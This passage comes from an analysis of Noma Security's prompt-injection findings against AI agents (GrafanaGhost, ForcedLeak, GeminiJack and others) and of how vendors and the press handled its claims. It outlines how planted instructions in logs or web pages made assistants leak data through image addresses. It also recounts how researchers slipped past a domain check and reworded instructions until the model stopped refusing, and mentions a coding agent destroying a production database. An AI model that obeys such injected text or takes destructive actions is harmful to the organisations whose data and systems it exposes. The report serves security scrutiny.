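The distinction is helpful but imprecise. A log of the DockerDash attack would show which tool ran but might not show that a label had caused it to run. In ContextCrush, poisoned instructions reached coding assistants through an MCP server, so a server can also steer a model's reasoning.

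Noma proposes a rule, "No Excessive CAP", that companies should limit an agent's capabilities, autonomy and permissions to what its job requires. This means fewer dangerous tools, fewer actions without human approval and access to less data. Noma presents the rule as an improvement on Meta's "Rule of Two", under which an agent working without supervision should be able to do at most two of three things: read untrusted content, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally.

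Noma objects that an agent can satisfy Meta's rule and still cause a disaster. It cites Replit's coding agent, which destroyed a production database with no attacker involved. The criticism is fair, since Meta designed its rule mainly to guard against prompt injection. But companies can clearly tell whether a particular agent meets Meta's rule, whereas they must each decide for themselves what counts as "excessive".

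### Where the pattern holds

Outside research supports the pattern in DockerDash, GeminiJack and GitLost. *GitInject* (2026) reproduced eleven prompt-injection cases in real GitHub workflows, across four families of AI tools, and looked for the easiest workflow change that would stop each type of attack. The cases are not meant to be exhaustive, so they cannot show how common vulnerable workflows are, but they do show that the problem extends well beyond the one workflow Noma configured.

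Noma compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website ran as a database command. Programmers learned to prevent it by sending commands and data separately. A Hacker News user quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) objected that this separation cannot work for agents, because people mean their text to be an instruction. The objection fits GitLost well, since the agent's job was to respond to whatever request the issue contained. It fits DockerDash less well, because developers don't intend labels as instructions, and a better design could treat them purely as information.

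AgentSmith and RufRoot don't fit the pattern, and developers could fix them by conventional means. Workflow Identity Hijacking also has a conventional fix, but each company has to find and rebuild its own workflows, including any that staff connected years ago and forgot.

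## How reliable are its claims, and how has the press handled them?

Most of what is known about these flaws comes from Noma's own demonstrations, which usually only the vendor can check. Vendors have mostly accepted Noma's accounts of how its attacks work, but its claims about how little a victim has to do are less reliable. In the clearest example, GrafanaGhost, the vendor fixed a flaw but rejected Noma's description of the attack.

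### The GrafanaGhost dispute

Companies use Grafana, an open-source program, to chart and monitor data such as server health, finances and customer records. Its AI assistant reads some of this data. On 7 April 2026 Noma announced that an outsider could make the assistant leak it.

CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* explained that the attacker starts with a specially built web address, which helps put hidden instructions where the assistant will read them. Grafana Labs, which makes the software, says the instructions were in the logs, but a summary on daily.dev places them on a web page the attacker controlled. In either case, the assistant treats a stranger's text as part of its task, then leaks private data through an image address, as in ForcedLeak.

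Grafana blocked images from outside domains to prevent this, but a flaw in the check let an outside address pass as an internal one. The model also detected and refused the researchers' first attempts, until they found wording that made the instructions look legitimate.

SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* quotes Noma as claiming "automatic data exfiltration with zero user interaction". Joe McManus, the chief information security officer of Grafana Labs, told the outlet that there was "no reasonable way to trigger an exploit of this", although the company had quickly patched the image flaw. He said a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow malicious instructions, even after it had pointed them out. Noma replied that the attack took fewer than two steps and that the user saw no warning, according to daily.dev's summary of a Dark Reading article.

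Both companies accept that the image component had a flaw and that Grafana Labs fixed it. McManus also acknowledged that the exploit could work if the user cooperated enough, so the companies mainly disagree about how much the user had to do. Grafana Labs said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. It also said no data had leaked from Grafana Cloud, its hosted service, but that statement doesn't cover companies that run Grafana on their own servers.

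Noma's literal claim of zero user interaction is hard to defend even on its own evidence. "Fewer than two steps" could mean one step. SecurityWeek describes the attack as starting when a user interacts with a log entry, and the daily.dev summary cites browsing logs as an example of normal use that would trigger it. An attack triggered by looking at a log would still be serious, and it would count as zero-click by the loose standard that press reports applied to SalesBleed.

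The public evidence is not enough to determine whether the user saw a warning. The model's early refusals fit Grafana's description of an assistant that flags malicious instructions, but Noma says it later bypassed those refusals. The two companies may be describing different versions of the attack, though neither has said so. A complete record of the user's requests and the assistant's replies would answer the question. Repeating the test now would require the unpatched software and the model the assistant used at the time.

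Bradley Smith, the deputy security chief at BeyondTrust, took a position between the two. He told SecurityWeek that leaking data through images was a well-known technique, and that its success here would depend on whether a company had turned on the AI features and restricted outgoing connections. Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection* reports that Smith suggested the findings might be "mostly hype" for well-protected companies. Smith was commenting on Noma's report, not on a test of the attack. Still, Noma seems to have found a real flaw and overstated how widely and easily an attacker could use it.

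### When the vendor agreed

Google told SecurityWeek that Noma had described its GeminiJack findings accurately and that Google had mitigated the flaw. This is strong evidence in Noma's favor, because Google had every reason to object if Noma had exaggerated. Google did not confirm that anyone had used the flaw to steal customer data.

Press accounts differ on when Noma reported the problem to Google. SecurityWeek, citing Noma, gives May 2025, while Infosecurity Magazine and SC Media give June. Either way, Google had about six months before Noma published in December, so the discrepancy does not affect the finding. According to SC Media, Google had resolved the problem by November but had not disclosed the technical details of its fix. Outsiders therefore cannot easily judge how well the fix would resist a variation on the attack, such as the one that later got past Salesforce's address filter.

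Salesforce was less explicit about ForcedLeak. It told Hackread that it was aware of "the vulnerability reported by Noma" and had released patches, but it neither disputed any part of Noma's account nor confirmed the details. Its fixes support Noma on the main technical points, because they closed the route Noma had described.

### Who set the scores

Noma, which found the ForcedLeak flaw, also gave it its severity score of 9.4, as Çelebi (2025) reported for the technology site Dataconomy. Four days after the disclosure, Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, repeated the score in *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). Readers could easily mistake a score on a government site for an official assessment.

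ForcedLeak appears to have no CVE number. The Hacker News gave one for EchoLeak but none for ForcedLeak, which BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* described as "CVE-pending". The missing number doesn't mean the flaw was trivial, because vendors often skip the CVE process for online services they repair themselves, where customers have no update to install. But it left no public record where another assessor could add a different score, as VulnCheck did for ContextCrush.

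Hackread gave no reason for the rise in ForcedLeak's CVSS score from 9.1 to 9.4, but a small change in judgment could explain it. Under version 3.1 of the standard, a flaw scores 9.1 if an outsider can easily exploit it over the internet, without an account or any action by a user, and can read and alter data on a large scale. It scores 9.4 if the attack can also slightly disrupt the service. Other combinations of ratings could produce the same scores, and Noma may have used a different version of the standard.

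In this example, the decision about user interaction affects the rating more than the disruption does. If an assessor counted the employee's request to Agentforce as user interaction, the score would fall from 9.4 to 8.3, and the rating from "critical" to "high". So the definition of "zero-click" can also determine how severe a flaw looks in a headline.

Hackread and CSO Online's *Zero‑click Grafana AI attack can enable enterprise data exfiltration* (2026) both called GrafanaGhost "critical", but there seems to be no published severity score to support the label. The reports by Hackread, CyberScoop and SecurityWeek contain neither a CVSS score nor a CVE number. Grafana Labs does publish both for other flaws. Its *Grafana security release*, for example, gives a CVE number and a score of 7.5 to a flaw that lets someone without a login take the service offline.

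GrafanaGhost could also be confused with an older account-takeover flaw that has almost the same name, CVE-2025-4123. The security vendor Aviatrix lists a video about the older flaw, "The Grafana Ghost Vulnerability", among the sources for its page on Noma's finding, but this doesn't show that GrafanaGhost has a CVE. RufRoot is much easier to check because it has its own CVE number and entries in two government databases.

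### What Noma stands to gain

Noma benefits when a flaw looks new, hard to see and impossible for companies' existing tools to catch. It uses its researchers' findings in its products, and Levi told CTech that research teams really compete to be the first to identify a new class of flaw.

That competition rewards a team for treating a variation as a new category, as Noma did with ForcedLeak and DockerDash. A new name can still help if it draws developers' attention to somewhere they had not thought to look, such as a software label.

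The commercial slant is most obvious in Noma's advice on GrafanaGhost. Levi told CyberScoop that the attack would be "effectively invisible" without runtime protection that understands how AI systems behave. Noma sells this kind of live monitoring as detection and response.

Levi is right that ordinary security tools cannot easily tell whether a user or a planted instruction caused the assistant to contact a server, but a company can block the connection without knowing the cause by refusing traffic to any server it has not approved. Smith said this was one of the controls that would affect the outcome. In comments to SecurityWeek, Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security firm Acalvio, also recommended blocking addresses at the network level and monitoring what an agent does. Grafana Labs fixed the vulnerability with a patch to its image-handling code.

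Noma's commercial motive is a good reason to check its claims, but it doesn't make them false, and Google confirmed one against its own interests. Vendors have motives too, and Grafana Labs was defending its own assistant when it said that nobody could reasonably exploit the flaw.

Noma's research also helps people who aren't its customers. The company reports flaws privately, and the resulting fixes by Google, Docker and Salesforce protected those companies' customers. Levi told CTech that the group's purpose is to hold AI vendors accountable as well as to develop products. That is partly a sales pitch, but the private reports that led to fixes are solid evidence for it.

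Noma's commercial motive matters most for claims that nobody else is likely to check. Google could test whether a planted document made Gemini leak data, but no vendor has much reason to test whether the technique was unprecedented or whether a customer needs a product like Noma's to detect it.

### How one report became many

Security and technology trade outlets published most of the coverage of these flaws and based many of their articles on Noma's report. General news organizations seem to have paid more attention to the company than to its discoveries. Reuters covered the 2025 funding round, and CTech, an Israeli business and technology site, interviewed Levi. None of the flaws appears to have become a major story outside the specialist press.

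For example, on the day of the GrafanaGhost disclosure, SiliconANGLE's *‘GrafanaGhost’ vulnerability allowed for silent data exfiltration through AI workflows* (2026) presented the flaw as a finding from a new Noma report, and CyberScoop and CSO Online also covered it. CSO Online asked Grafana Labs for comment but got no immediate reply. CyberScoop added McManus's denial at 12:43 that afternoon, and SecurityWeek and Hackread also updated their articles.

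Those updates gave readers the information they needed to question Noma's account, but they did not always change the emphasis of the coverage. CyberScoop kept its headline about an attack "without leaving a trace" and still said in its opening paragraph that the attack required no user interaction. Grafana's denial came at the end, so a reader who stopped after the first few paragraphs would have seen only Noma's version.

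Other outlets kept repeating the disputed claim. On 9 April, two days after the denial, Underhill (2026) wrote in eSecurity Planet that attackers could extract data "without user interaction" (*GrafanaGhost Flaw Allows Silent Data Exfiltration*). In late May, Levi discussed the research on a podcast episode, The CyberWire's *Ghosted by Grafana* (2026), whose show notes used nearly the same words and left out Grafana's objection.

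Comments from other security vendors can make a claim look better supported than it is. Hackread and Infosecurity Magazine's *GrafanaGhost Exploit Bypasses AI Guardrails for Silent Data Exfiltration* both quoted Varadarajan as saying that AI had created a "massive security blind spot". In the Infosecurity article, Varadarajan also said that indirect prompt injection needs no user interaction, the point Grafana disputed. Neither article suggests that Acalvio had tested the attack. Smith's more skeptical comment shows that asking another vendor can be worthwhile, but even an informed opinion does not replace a second test of the attack.

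News of ForcedLeak spread in a similar way. SC Media's *New Salesforce AI agent vulnerability enables data compromise* was a short item based on Hackread's article, which drew on research that Noma had shared with Hackread. ThaiCERT's notice and the Dataconomy article depended on the same demonstration as these two reports, though all four would look separate in a search.

The more careful articles made that dependence clear. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025), published on the news site Salesforce Ben, attributed the technical claims to Noma throughout, mentioned the company's recent funding and printed Salesforce's response. SecurityWeek did the same, and its article said that attackers "could have" used the flaw to steal data. But its headline said that a hack had "enabled CRM data theft", which sounds like a report of a crime. The Register asked Salesforce whether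 anyone had abused the flaw, which was the right question, but got no answer.

### From demonstration to reported harm

TechRepublic published two articles that went well beyond the evidence. The first, *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI* (Ticong, 2025), says that "millions of users were affected" but gives no source for the number and includes no comment from Google. Ticong may have meant that millions of people used a vulnerable product, but even that would need a source. Ticong also described Google as "scrambling to contain" the flaw on 11 December, after Google had already resolved it.

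The second article, *GrafanaGhost* (Freestone, 2026), was written by Tim Freestone, the chief strategy officer of Kiteworks, which sells data security. TechRepublic gives his job in a note at the end. Freestone wrote that the flaw "silently exfiltrated financial metrics, infrastructure telemetry, and customer records", as if somebody had stolen them. He cites a Kiteworks report in support of his argument, and Kiteworks makes the same argument on its own site in *Unveiling GrafanaGhost*.

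Freestone also described the attack differently, saying that privileged background processes read the attacker's instructions and built a dashboard without any user involvement. This contradicts McManus and goes further than Noma's claim of fewer than two steps, yet the article gives no source for it and doesn't mention that Grafana disputed the attack. A company that believed Freestone's version would concentrate on restricting background processes rather than on what its staff ask the assistant to do.

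The same confusion appears in a database that people might use to count harm from AI, a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor uses AI to summarize and classify news reports. Its entry on Grafana, *GrafanaGhost AI Vulnerability Enables Silent Data Exfiltration*, classifies the flaw as an "AI Incident" and cites "realized harm rather than a potential risk", but there is no public evidence of that harm. Its entry on Gemini, *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), likewise states that the flaw "directly led to harm".

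The wording of security news may help explain the mistake. A statement that a flaw "allowed attackers to exfiltrate" data describes what was possible, but it is easily misread as saying that they did. The monitor also covers hazards, a better label for a weakness that researchers had demonstrated and vendors had fixed. The OECD marks the text as AI-generated and warns readers not to report it as its official view. Even so, anyone who counted the monitor's incidents without checking these entries would record two demonstrations as two cases of harm.
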